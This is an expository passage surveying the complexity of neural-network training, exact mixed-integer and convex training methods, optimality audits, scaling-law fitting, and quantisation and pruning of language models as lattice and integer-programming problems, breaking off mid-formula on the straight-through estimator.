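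In general, for D examples, n inputs and w hidden neurons, the running time grows as 2ʷDⁿʷ times a polynomial. If n and w are fixed, this is polynomial in D. For the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the exponent of D would be 78,400.

*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) points out a small gap in the published argument, though the algorithm is still correct. Arora and colleagues bound the number of splits by twice the number of ways to choose n of the D points. In the example this gives 999,000, which is two fewer than the actual number. More importantly, counting the splits doesn't produce a list of them. Brand and colleagues supply the missing step by showing that a small group of points determines a boundary for each split, so an algorithm can find every split by going through the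 groups.

Arora and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could run in time polynomial in both the number of examples and the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that none can unless P = NP. Even with only two inputs, deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-hard.

Their proof uses a function shaped like a levee, which rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. Four ReLUs can build one. Writing (a)₊ for max(0, a), its height is

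(t + 2)₊ − (t + 1)₊ − (t − 1)₊ + (t − 2)₊, with t = x₂ − sx₁,

where s sets the direction in which the levee runs across the plane. Froese and Hertrich arrange data points so that four ReLUs can fit them only with a levee in one of a few chosen directions. Fitting the points therefore means making a discrete choice, although every weight is a real number. Many such choices together can represent a logical formula, and an exact fit exists only if the formula has a solution.

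They also show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent of D must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even for an exact fit with four ReLUs. The hypothesis is that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### A second output

With one output, the training question is in NP. The signs and splits can serve as the proof of a "yes", because a checker can then solve the convex problem that remains. This argument does not work with two outputs, because rescaling can fix only one of a neuron's two outgoing weights, which leaves products of unknowns in the problem.

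*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs is complete for the class ∃ℝ, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. An example is whether any X and Y satisfy X² + Y² ≤ 1 and Y² ≥ 2X² − 1, which X = Y = 0 does. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and most researchers believe that ∃ℝ contains harder ones.

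The proof represents each unknown number by the slope of a strip of the network's function. Where strips cross, a data point can force their slopes to satisfy X + Y = Z. A network with one output can express only linear relations this way, but with two outputs, the same hidden neurons shape two functions at once, and data points can also force XY = 1. Constraints of these two forms are enough to express any problem in ∃ℝ.

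*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) gave an earlier completeness proof using architectures with specially chosen missing connections. Those networks would have been easy to train if fully connected, so the hardness could be attributed to the missing connections, an explanation the later result rules out.

Bertschinger and colleagues also found training sets of whole numbers for which every optimal network has irrational weights. A computer cannot store such weights exactly as ordinary numbers, whatever the precision. In the mixed-integer program, the on/off choices alone make training NP-hard, and the products of unknowns add the difficulty of solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

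### Weights with finitely many digits

Real training stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so some of this hardness may depend on assuming ideal real numbers. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) require every weight to be a fraction whose length in bits is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Training a ReLU network of any depth is then NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the weights are short enough to serve as a proof, which a checker can verify by running the network exactly in polynomial time.

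Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training deep networks is instead #P-hard when the activation functions are polynomials of degree two or more, such as a². The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which researchers believe is harder than deciding whether one exists. Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, whereas a ReLU layer only adds digits. Fifty layers of squaring can therefore turn the number 10 into one with more than 10¹⁵ digits.

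The proof relies on the identity

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²),

which lets a network multiply by squaring. The network can then carry out any sequence of additions and multiplications, and finding one particular binary digit of the result is #P-hard. To turn this into a training problem, Doron-Arad and Mossel use a loss function that reads off that digit, which no developer would use. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers, they obtain a somewhat weaker result.

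The contrast also depends on exact arithmetic inside the network. Real chips round every intermediate result, and Doron-Arad and Mossel note that a pass through the network then takes polynomial time for smooth activations too. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence about why developers prefer ReLUs. Training ReLU networks remains NP-hard, but the theorem does show that the problem is in NP, and not only in ∃ℝ, once the weights must be short enough to write down.

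### Networks of constant size

In all the hardness results for ReLU networks so far, either the number of inputs or the number of neurons grows. If both are fixed and only the number of examples grows, an algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds the best weights for a network with one hidden layer and one output in polynomial time. Brand and colleagues extend this to networks with several hidden layers and several outputs, if each hidden neuron has only one outgoing connection.

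Under this condition, every weight beyond the first layer can again be rescaled to 1 or −1. The algorithm lists the splits layer by layer. For examples that turn on the same earlier neurons, the next neuron's input is the same linear function of the example, so within each such group a flat boundary again separates "on" from "off". Once all the splits are fixed, a convex quadratic program finds the remaining weights.

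| Inputs | Neurons | ReLU network | Finding the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| growing | one | no hidden neurons | NP-hard |
| two | growing | one hidden layer, one output | NP-complete |
| two | growing | one hidden layer, two outputs | ∃ℝ-complete |
| fixed | fixed | one outgoing connection per hidden neuron | polynomial time |
| fixed | fixed | any connections | open |

Brand and colleagues call the last case wide open. They suggest avoiding it by copying each neuron that has several outgoing connections until every copy has just one. The new network has the same depth, can compute everything the old one could, and can be trained in polynomial time. But the copies can take different weights, so the best larger network may compute a function that the original can't.

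"Polynomial" is also a generous word here. For two inputs and four neurons, the exponent of the number of examples is proportional to 128.

Choosing the size of the network is hard too. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) considers the fewest hidden neurons a network needs to approximate a given function to a given accuracy. The function is given as a ReLU network, not as a training set. Lee translates logical formulas into such functions. The smallest network needs no hidden neurons if the formula has no solution, and at least d + 2 if it has one, where d is the number of inputs. It is therefore hard even to tell whether the function needs any hidden neurons.

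### From the worst case to real data

An NP-hardness theorem means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best weights for every training set. It doesn't show that any particular training set is hard, and the ones in the proofs are artificial. Matena and Raffel (2022), in *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks*, noticed that the reductions they knew of for ReLUs relied on exact alignments between data points. In one of them, after an arbitrarily small shift of the points, the lowest loss no longer represents the set cover problem as intended.

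Real measurements rarely line up so exactly, so the hardness proof might not have applied to them, but Matena and Raffel modified it to work without alignments. Their experiments still suggest that typical cases may be easier than the worst case. In these experiments, a greedy search that moves between neighbouring on/off patterns found better solutions than gradient descent on small problems with few neurons.

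Froese and Hertrich point out that a network with at least as many hidden ReLUs as training examples can fit any data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different labels. Some choice of weights then meets every error threshold, and the hard cases all have fewer hidden neurons than examples. Large networks are part of the reason gradient descent does better in practice than these theorems might suggest.

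Changing the model can also remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest describe a variant of their network that is also NP-complete to train, in which the output neuron computes the exclusive-or of the two hidden neurons. But a single threshold neuron can classify any data that this variant can, if it also receives the products of all pairs of the original inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. The hardness of training one architecture may therefore not matter to a developer who only wants good predictions.

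The theorems suggest that the time needed to prove a set of weights optimal can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, but they don't give the size at which exact training becomes impractical. Plant location is also NP-hard, yet solvers have handled practical cases since the 1960s, so the limit for neural networks has to be found by experiment.

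## How far do exact solvers get at training networks?

In published experiments, exact solvers have trained whole networks with about 16 hidden neurons on a few hundred examples. Gradient descent routinely handles far larger networks and datasets. Exact solvers get further when most of the weights are already fixed or the model has only a few parameters.

### Binarised networks

The first experiments used binarised networks, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs −1 or 1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum. As with low-precision weights, linear constraints can then express each product of unknowns exactly, so training becomes a MILP.

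Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on 10 to 100 MNIST digits, with a two-hour limit. They combined integer programming with constraint programming, a search method that repeatedly removes values the constraints rule out. Their programs required the network to classify every training example correctly, while either minimising the number of nonzero weights or maximising the margins, meaning the distances of the weighted sums from zero. Bernardelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Linear Ensembles for Robust and Sparse Training of Few-Bit Neural Networks*, report that the combined method outperformed the usual gradient method for binarised networks.

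Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, let the weights be real numbers and restricted only the neurons' outputs to two values. The constant M requires limits on the weights, which cause difficulty for ReLU networks but not for these. Dividing a threshold neuron's weights and threshold by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged, so limiting them to between −1 and 1 excludes no network. But the number of integer variables still grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and Kurtz and Bah warn that training on large sets may be impossible. Their experiments used 160 examples and took 24 hours, according to Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*.

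### A direct comparison with gradient training

Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith dropped the requirement of a perfect fit and tried three objectives. The first counts correct answers. The second is a hinge loss, which penalises an output unless it is on the correct side of zero by a margin of one half. The third counts the outputs that reach this margin. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to train binarised networks with 16 hidden neurons on 100 MNIST digits. They also reran the two earlier programs and a gradient method for the same kind of network. The table gives averages over five runs.

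| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte, fewest weights | 8.8% | 10.3% | 120 min (limit) |
| Toro Icarte, largest margins | 8.8% | 10.3% | 120 min (limit) |
| Solver, correct answers | 97.8% | 31.3% | 48 min |
| Solver, outputs reaching the margin | 69.2% | 33.9% | 120 min (limit) |
| Solver, hinge loss | 100% | 51.1% | 31 min |
| Gradient method | 70.0% | 43.1% | 17 min |

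The older programs did no better than guessing among ten digits. The hinge loss beat the gradient method by eight percentage points, but the choice of objective made a larger difference. Two of the solver's networks fitted the training digits almost equally well, but their test accuracies differed by 20 points.

The gradient method is also a weak baseline here, because the sign function, like rounding, has zero slope almost everywhere. Gradient descent does far better with real weights, ReLUs and the full MNIST training data. Aftabi and colleagues trained two classifiers this way, and the smaller one, with 70 hidden ReLUs, had a test accuracy of 94.3%.

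These runs don't give optimality gaps, although the paper's title refers to optimal training. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith stopped the solver once training accuracy was above 90%, partly to save time and partly because they expected the true optimum to overfit on so little data. In 2024, Aftabi and colleagues still described solving binarised networks to optimality as an unresolved challenge.

### More data and fewer neurons

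On two smaller classification tasks, solver and gradient training were about equally accurate. The first, Adult, is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With up to 280 training examples and a time limit of ten hours, the hinge and margin objectives slightly outperformed gradient descent on test data, but their solving times rose steeply beyond 200 examples. On the second task, which uses medical data on heart disease, both objectives and gradient descent reached 78–82% accuracy with 200 examples.

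Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith also let the weights take larger whole-number values, from −15 to 15. This allowed many more networks, but the search took less time with the margin objective, probably because good networks became easier to find.

A solver can also choose the number of neurons during training. With 800 examples from the Adult dataset and a small penalty for each hidden neuron, the average number of hidden neurons fell from 16 to 2.2, while test accuracy stayed at 78%. That accuracy is only slightly better than always predicting an income of $50,000 or less, which would be right for about 76% of the people in the test data. Every run reached the ten-hour limit.

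To use more data, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith split 25,000 examples into 250 batches of 100 and trained a separate network on each. They averaged the weights, giving more influence to networks with higher validation accuracy, then narrowed the range of allowed weights around the average and repeated the process. The final network had a test accuracy of 83.8%, against 83.7% for SGD, but training took over five hours instead of five minutes. More processors would shorten the training time, because the batches can run in parallel. The final network isn't guaranteed to be optimal, since an average of networks that are each optimal for 100 examples needn't be optimal for all 25,000.

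Bernardelli and colleagues instead divide the classes, training one few-bit network for each pair and classifying by a vote among the networks. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each program contains only the examples of two digits. Huchette and colleagues conclude from this line of work that integer programming can produce high-quality networks, especially in their performance on new data, and that considerable room for improvement remains. The comparisons by Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith support the claim about quality only for small training sets and few-bit weights.

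### A convex form of training

The on/off choices can also be handled without integer variables. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a convex program if the network is wide enough and the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights.

A neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight a has the penalty (β/2)(a² + ‖u‖²), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the penalty. Among these rescalings, the penalty is lowest when |a| = ‖u‖, where it equals β|a|‖u‖. The vector p = |a|u and the sign of a therefore describe the neuron, and its penalty is β‖p‖.

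Now group the neurons by their on/off pattern on the training examples. Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign can merge into one by adding their vectors. The merged neuron has the same pattern, gives the same total output on every training example, and costs no more, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. Each pattern i therefore needs only two vectors, pᵢ for positive outgoing weights and qᵢ for negative ones. The program is

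minimise Σₖ ℓ(oₖ, yₖ) + β Σᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖),

where the output oₖ on example k is the sum of xₖ·(pᵢ − qᵢ) over the patterns that are on for that example. The constraints keep each vector in its pattern: xₖ·pᵢ and xₖ·qᵢ must be at least zero if pattern i is on for example k, and at most zero if it is off. The outputs are linear in the unknowns, lengths are convex and the constraints are linear, so the program is convex for any convex loss.

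The three training pairs used earlier, (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1), allow only two useful patterns, one for each sign of the weight. Let s be the network's slope for positive inputs and t its output at −1. With squared error and β = 0.4, the program minimises

(s − 1)² + (2s)² + (t − 1)² + 0.4(|s| + |t|).

The optimum is s = 0.16 and t = 0.8, which requires two hidden neurons, one for each side of zero. Gradient descent on the same network can get stuck with both neurons on the positive side, where neither responds to the third example.

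The difficulty now lies in the number of patterns. For 1,000 points in the plane there are up to 999,002, as counted earlier. With two weights and a bias in each vector, the convex program has about 6 million unknowns and 2 billion inequalities. That is enormous, but it is a single convex problem, whereas listing every combination of splits for just three neurons meant solving more than 10¹⁸ convex problems. For general data, the number of patterns grows roughly as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of independent inputs, so listing them all is infeasible for images with 784 pixels.

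With the convex program, the width of the hidden layer also can't be fixed in advance. One more neuron than there are training examples is always enough. A network of that width can always fit the training data exactly, so the convex program is useful for finding the best compromise between fit and penalty.

When there are too many patterns to list, a developer can draw random weight vectors and keep only the patterns they produce. The reduced program is still convex and its solution is still a real network, but a pattern that was left out might allow a better one. Its optimum is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and proving that the network is near-optimal also requires a lower bound.

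In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) compute such a lower bound for a small ReLU network added to a larger network whose weights stay fixed. They assign each training example a number, called a dual value, and check whether any possible neuron would score higher under these values than its penalty. If one would, they add it to the network and repeat the check. If none would, the dual values give a valid lower bound. Operations researchers use the same idea, called column generation, for linear programs with too many variables to write down. In 36 random tests whose inputs had only two independent dimensions, the median relative gap between the upper and lower bounds was less than 0.01%. The method depends on checking every possible neuron, which becomes hard again when the inputs have many independent dimensions.

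### Certificates for networks trained by gradient descent

Most of *Training Under Challenge*, published in August 2026, deals with a different task, auditing a network that gradient descent has already trained. A flat training curve could mean that the network is optimal or that it is stuck. The audit fixes the architecture, the data and the loss, then builds competing networks using procedures chosen in advance. If a competitor has a lower loss, the original network is suboptimal by at least the difference. Anyone can check this by running the competitor.

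One such procedure keeps the hidden layers fixed and recomputes the output layer. With squared error this is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve exactly even when there are many hidden layers. Other procedures retrain one block of layers, restart part of the network, or continue training. A network passes if none of these procedures improves on it by more than a set tolerance.

Yeganegi and colleagues tried the audit on networks trained to remove noise from images, using five levels of precision and three random seeds for each. They then adopted the better networks and measured image quality in decibels (dB) on separate images. The table gives medians.

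| Bits per weight / activation | Reduction in loss found | Gain in image quality |
|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 | 0.003% | 0.00 dB |
| 8 / 8 | 0.003% | 0.00 dB |
| 4 / 4 | 38.5% | 1.88 dB |
| 2 / 4 | 10.8% | 0.80 dB |
| 1 / 2 | 23.9% | 1.20 dB |

At low precision, training had stopped well short of the best reachable loss. A follow-up experiment tested whether those networks just needed more training. With more of the same training, all five four-bit networks passed, but only one of the five two-bit networks did. All five two-bit networks passed after training that alternated between the output layer and the rest of the network.

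The audit and repairs took 0.60 hours on an A100 data-centre chip, compared with 0.54 hours for the original training. At the same ratio, auditing and repairing a large language model would double the computing time needed to produce it. Yeganegi and colleagues suggest running quick checks routinely and saving the slower ones for important models.

Passing the audit doesn't prove that a network is optimal, because the audit may have left out the procedure that would have found a better one. Yeganegi and colleagues construct a network with two ReLUs, one of which is inactive on every training example. The audit recomputes the output layer exactly and sets the result as a target, training reaches the target, and the cycle repeats forever. Changing the output weights can't activate the inactive ReLU, so the loss approaches a positive value even though zero is possible.

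To bound the gap from above, the procedures must together be able to reduce every kind of remaining error. Yeganegi and colleagues tested a bound of this type on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 24 images. They trained the network to imitate another of the same architecture, so they knew that the minimum loss was zero. The bound was 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap. But its formula assumes a minimum loss of zero, and when that is known, the loss already gives the gap. The test therefore confirms that the bound is valid and reasonably tight, but doesn't show that it would add information about a network whose minimum loss is unknown. A version that protected against the worst possible error was 480 to 6,449 times the true gap.

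### Fitting scaling laws to proven optimality

Developers also solve much smaller nonconvex problems around training. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers fit one to a series of small models and use it to plan large ones. The most common form has five parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A₁N^(−α₁) + A₂D^(−α₂),

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The standard method runs a local optimiser from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result.

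In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced this with branch and bound. They first rewrote the parameters so that increasing any of them would never lower the losses predicted for the data. Each power-law term in x, where x is N or D, becomes C·rˢ. Here r = e^(−α), C is the term's value at x_min, the smallest x in the data, and s = ln(x/x_min), which is never negative.

This makes bounds easy to compute. In a region where each parameter lies within a given range, the lowest parameter values give the lowest prediction for every model in the data, and the highest values give the highest. Suppose the predictions for one model lie between 2.0 and 2.4 and its measured loss was 2.5. Every curve in the region then has an error of at least log(2.5/2.4), or about 0.04, on that model. Averaging the penalties for these minimum errors across all models gives a lower bound on the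 fitting loss. The bound is loose at first, because different models may need different parameters to reach their smallest errors, but it tightens as the algorithm splits the region into smaller ones.

On four published sets of training runs, the standard method with 3,125 starting points gave fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum. These differences were at most about 0.00001 in absolute terms, but they mattered for prediction. Mlodozeniec and Frei found other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard result and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

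Better optimisation narrows this range but doesn't always remove the disagreement. In an artificial example with ten data points, two curves with fitting losses within 1% of the proven minimum disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how common such disagreement is. For the real datasets, they could prove that a fit was nearly optimal, but proving the full range of predictions at such small tolerances exceeded their computing budget. They found the factors of 14 to 146 by local search, so the true ranges may be wider.

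Some of these guarantees are therefore already near their limit at five parameters. In the worst case, halving the tolerance doubles the bound on the number of steps once for each parameter, so the bound grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 for a five-parameter scaling law. For a network with only 100 weights, the factor would be about 10³⁰.

### Sizes and purposes that suit exact training

Exact solvers are a realistic choice for training a whole network when there are at most a few hundred examples, a few dozen neurons and only a few possible values per weight. Even at that size, gradient training is usually faster and often as accurate. Solvers make more sense when there is an additional requirement, such as using as few neurons as possible for a device with little memory, because an integer program can include that requirement directly.

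In larger networks, exact methods are more useful for individual parts, such as an output layer trained with squared error. They can also show whether a method that uses less compute misses much of the possible improvement, as in the low-precision networks. Proven global optimality is most valuable for small fits that guide expensive decisions. A developer planning a large training run needs to know whether another scaling law fits the same data equally well but gives a very different forecast. A single run of a local optimiser can't rule that out.

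## Where does deep learning solve integer programs in practice?

Exact solvers can train only very small networks, but developers approximately solve integer programs with billions of variables whenever they compress a large language model. They start from trained weights and either store each one in a few bits (quantisation) or set many of them to zero (pruning). The 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 GB at 16 bits each but about 61 GB at 3 bits, which fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

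These programs are simpler than the ones for training because they usually cover one layer at a time. The developer runs a small set of texts (the calibration data) through the model and records the layer's inputs. The new weights only have to reproduce the layer's weighted sums on those inputs. Since the inputs are known numbers, the program has no products of two unknowns, and it needs no binary variables for activation functions.

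### Quantisation as a lattice problem

Take one neuron with trained weights w, and let q be its quantised weights, each a whole number times a step size s. The aim is to change the neuron's weighted sum as little as possible:

minimise (w − q)ᵀH(w − q),

where Hᵢⱼ is the average product of inputs i and j over the calibration data. This is the average squared change in the weighted sum. The objective is a convex quadratic with one integer variable per weight, and more calibration data changes H without adding variables. The layers that Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, measured in three current language models have between 2,048 and 14,336 inputs. At 4 bits per weight, a neuron with 2,048 inputs has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible settings.

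An example with two weights shows why rounding each weight separately can give a needlessly large error. Let w = (0.4, 0.4), s = 1 and H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. If d = w − q, the error is d₁² + 1.8d₁d₂ + d₂². Rounding each weight to the nearest integer gives (0, 0), with an error of 0.608, while (0, 1) has an error of 0.088. The two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, so the output depends mainly on the sum of the weights. That sum is originally 0.8, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

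Since H can be written as BᵀB, the error is the squared distance between Bw and Bq. The points Bq, for all whole-number vectors q, form a lattice, which is a regular but usually slanted grid, so quantisation means finding the lattice point closest to Bw. This is the closest vector problem, which also arises in cryptography and satellite navigation. It is NP-hard, even to approximate within a constant factor.

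In the example, B can have the columns (0.9, 0.436) and (1, 0). The lattice points then lie on horizontal lines 0.436 apart, one line for each value of q₁, and are spaced 1 apart along each line. The target Bw is the point (0.76, 0.174).

### GPTQ and Babai's algorithm

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, finds an approximate solution as follows:

1. Compute H from the calibration data, and add a small constant to its diagonal for numerical stability.
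2. Round the first weight of every neuron in the layer to the nearest allowed value.
3. Adjust the weights that are still unrounded to compensate. If weight j has moved from wⱼ to qⱼ, add (qⱼ − wⱼ)(H⁻¹)ᵢⱼ/(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ to each remaining weight i. Here H covers only weight j and the weights after it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next weight until none are left.

In the example, rounding the first weight to 0 moves the second from 0.4 to 0.76, which rounds to 1, so the result is (0, 1).

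Step 3 finds the best values for the remaining weights if fractions are allowed, so it solves a relaxation. GPTQ follows a single path down a branch-and-bound tree without backtracking. A full search of the example would also try q₁ = 1, where the relaxation gives a bound of 0.068, and would find the equally good solution (1, 0). All values of q₁ other than 0 and 1 have bounds above 0.37, so (0, 1) is optimal.

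GPTQ is fast because it rounds the weights of every neuron in the same order. Its predecessor, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose a different order for each neuron, so it had to update a separate inverse matrix for each one. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order gives similar errors in large layers. It also lets all neurons share the matrix calculations, which cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. GPTQ quantised models with 175 billion weights in about four GPU hours.

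Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* that GPTQ, if it handles the weights from last to first, is identical to an algorithm that László Babai published in 1986 for the closest vector problem. Birnick (2025) gave a shorter, independent proof in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*. Babai's algorithm divides the lattice into parallel planes, picks the plane nearest to the target, projects the target onto it, and repeats the process within that plane. In the example, the planes are the horizontal lines. The target's height of 0.174 is closer to 0 than to 0.436, so q₁ = 0. The projection lands at 0.76, which is GPTQ's adjusted weight, and the nearest lattice point on the line is at 1.

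Each step misses by at most half the distance between neighbouring planes, and the misses are at right angles to each other. This gives the bound

error ≤ ¼ Σⱼ sⱼ²dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the average square of the part of input j that a linear formula can't predict from the inputs whose weights are still unrounded. In the example, d₁ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and d₂ = 1, so the bound is 0.2975. GPTQ's error of 0.088 is well below it, but separate rounding exceeds it.

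Babai also bounded the error relative to the optimum. Here the squared error is at most 1 + 1/0.19, or about 6.3, times the minimum, so if the error is 0.088, the minimum is at least 0.014. This gives a valid but loose optimality gap without any search. The ratio can be much larger in layers with thousands of inputs.

Both guarantees assume every whole number is available. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, and GPTQ clips any weight that its adjustments push outside the range. If the example allowed only −1 and 0, the second weight would go from 0.76 to 0 and the error would be 0.608, twice the bound. The two algorithms still match when both clip, but the bound no longer holds. Chen and colleagues therefore designed versions that never clip. One stores the 1–5% of weights that overflow separately, and another uses a variable-length code with more bits for rare large values. Both were more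 accurate than the original GPTQ. Even without clipping, the bound covers only one layer's error on the calibration data, not the loss of the whole model.

### Better searches and better lattices

Because of the link to lattices, methods that cryptographers already use might also improve quantisation. Basis reduction, for example, describes the same lattice with shorter and more nearly perpendicular vectors, which can greatly improve Babai's result. Birnick proposed it for quantisation, but Li found little benefit in practice. On 24 layers of real language models, once the weights were in a good order, the standard reduction method lowered the sum in Babai's bound by at most 0.37%.

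Trying several roundings also brings limited gains. *OJBKQ* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates five randomised solutions in addition to Babai's and keeps the best of the six. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. With Llama 3 8B at 3 bits, the extra candidates reduced perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set from 8.19 to 8.16. Changing the objective reduced it further, to 7.87. On another test set, C4, the extra candidates helped more than the new objective, but both effects were below 0.1.

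The objective needs changing because compression errors accumulate. Once the developer has quantised the early layers, later layers receive slightly different inputs. The developer can then fit each later layer to reproduce either its original weights' output on these altered inputs or its output in the original model. *CoreQ* (Cha, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that aiming fully for the original model's output can overfit the calibration data, so it uses a compromise between the two targets, chosen for each layer. For Llama 3 8B at 3 bits, with a shared scale for every 128 weights, perplexity was 9.87 with GPTQ and 8.42 with CoreQ's method. Keeping four partial solutions at each step instead of one gave 8.60, a difference within the variation between runs. The wider search helped in other settings, for example reducing the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 8.41 to 8.03 when each neuron had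 one scale.

A developer can also change the lattice itself. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) compares quantisation methods with an information-theoretic limit, the fewest bits per weight with which any method could reach a given error. Depending on H, GPTQ can need arbitrarily many more bits than this limit. The paper's own method uses a different step size for each input so that all the plane spacings become equal, and it stays within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit for every H. In the two-weight example, the first weight's step would be 2.3 times the second's, which would save 0.22 bits per weight at the same error.

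The limit is used like a solver's lower bound, but it is an average over random Gaussian weights, so it is not a bound for a particular layer. The analysis also assumes small steps and variable-length codes. Li found that WaterSIC's step sizes gave no gain in ordinary 3-bit and 4-bit formats.

Many developers instead apply a random rotation to the weights and inputs, which changes the lattice but not the layer's function. Li proved that, in the worst case, rotated GPTQ can still need 2 to 5 more bits per weight than WaterSIC for matrices as uneven as those in real models. Across 96 real layers, however, the median difference was 0.04 bits and the largest was 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits, plain GPTQ had a perplexity of 12.81, rotated GPTQ 7.85 and WaterSIC 7.76, compared with 7.22 for the original model. Real layers are thus much easier than the worst case, and little is left to gain after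 a rotation.

### Pruning with a limit on nonzero weights

Pruning minimises the same quadratic error but allows at most k nonzero weights. Once the developer has chosen which weights to remove, the rest can take any value, so finding them is an ordinary least-squares problem. The choice is the hard part, since there are about 10¹²³¹ ways to remove half the weights from a neuron that has 4,096.

Current methods go back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and colleagues published in the early 1990s. It removes the weight m whose removal adds the least error, as measured by wₘ²/(H⁻¹)ₘₘ, and adjusts the others to compensate. The adjustment is GPTQ's step 3 with qₘ = 0, because GPTQ's formula comes from this line of work. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight without adjusting the second gives an error of 0.16. Moving the second weight to 0.76 reduces it to 0.03.

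SparseGPT (2023) brought this method to large language models. *SpenseGPT* (2026) explains that SparseGPT works through a layer column by column and adjusts only the weights in later columns to compensate, so that all neurons can share the matrix calculations. The order matters more here than Frantar and colleagues found for quantisation. *ROSE* (2026) reports lower errors than SparseGPT when the columns and blocks with the largest expected errors are processed first, while many weights can still be adjusted to compensate. Reversing that order made the errors larger.

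Other methods replace the greedy choice with constrained optimisation. ALPS (2024), as described in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), chooses the zeros and the remaining weights together. It alternates between updating one copy of the weights to minimise the error and another to satisfy the sparsity limit, using multipliers to bring the copies together. SparseFW, from *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025), relaxes each keep-or-remove decision to a number between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting convex problem.

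*OPTIMA* (2025) uses another method to decide which weights to set to zero, then computes the values of the remaining weights by quadratic programming. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose unpruned version has a perplexity of 5.84 and an average accuracy of 63.9% on six tasks.

| Method that chose the zeros | Perplexity, method's own weights | Perplexity, quadratic program | Accuracy, method's own weights | Accuracy, quadratic program |
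|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 9.64 | 9.37 | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| SparseGPT | 9.30 | 9.33 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Thanos | 9.27 | 9.35 | 57.6% | 56.9% |

Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so the quadratic program improves on it. SparseGPT and Thanos already adjust them greedily, and more careful optimisation did not improve their results on this model. On Llama 3.2 3B, however, it raised SparseGPT's average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points but also slightly raised perplexity. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports that, in a test of AI-assisted research, an AI agent found a simple heuristic correction that captured 92% of the improvement available from full least squares.

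A better solution to the layer's integer program, meaning one with lower error, also doesn't always give a better model. SparseFW greatly reduced the layer's error, but perplexity didn't reliably fall until its developers protected some of the weights that a simpler method had ranked as important. Without that protection, the optimiser tended to remove weights that mattered to the model as a whole.

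### The straight-through estimator

Developers can also train a model with quantised weights on the loss they care about, instead of matching one layer at a time. The obstacle is again the zero slope of rounding. The straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville introduced, avoids this by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. The developer keeps a full-precision copy w of the weights, computes the loss with the rounded weights q(w), and updates

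w ← w − α∇ℓ(q(w)),

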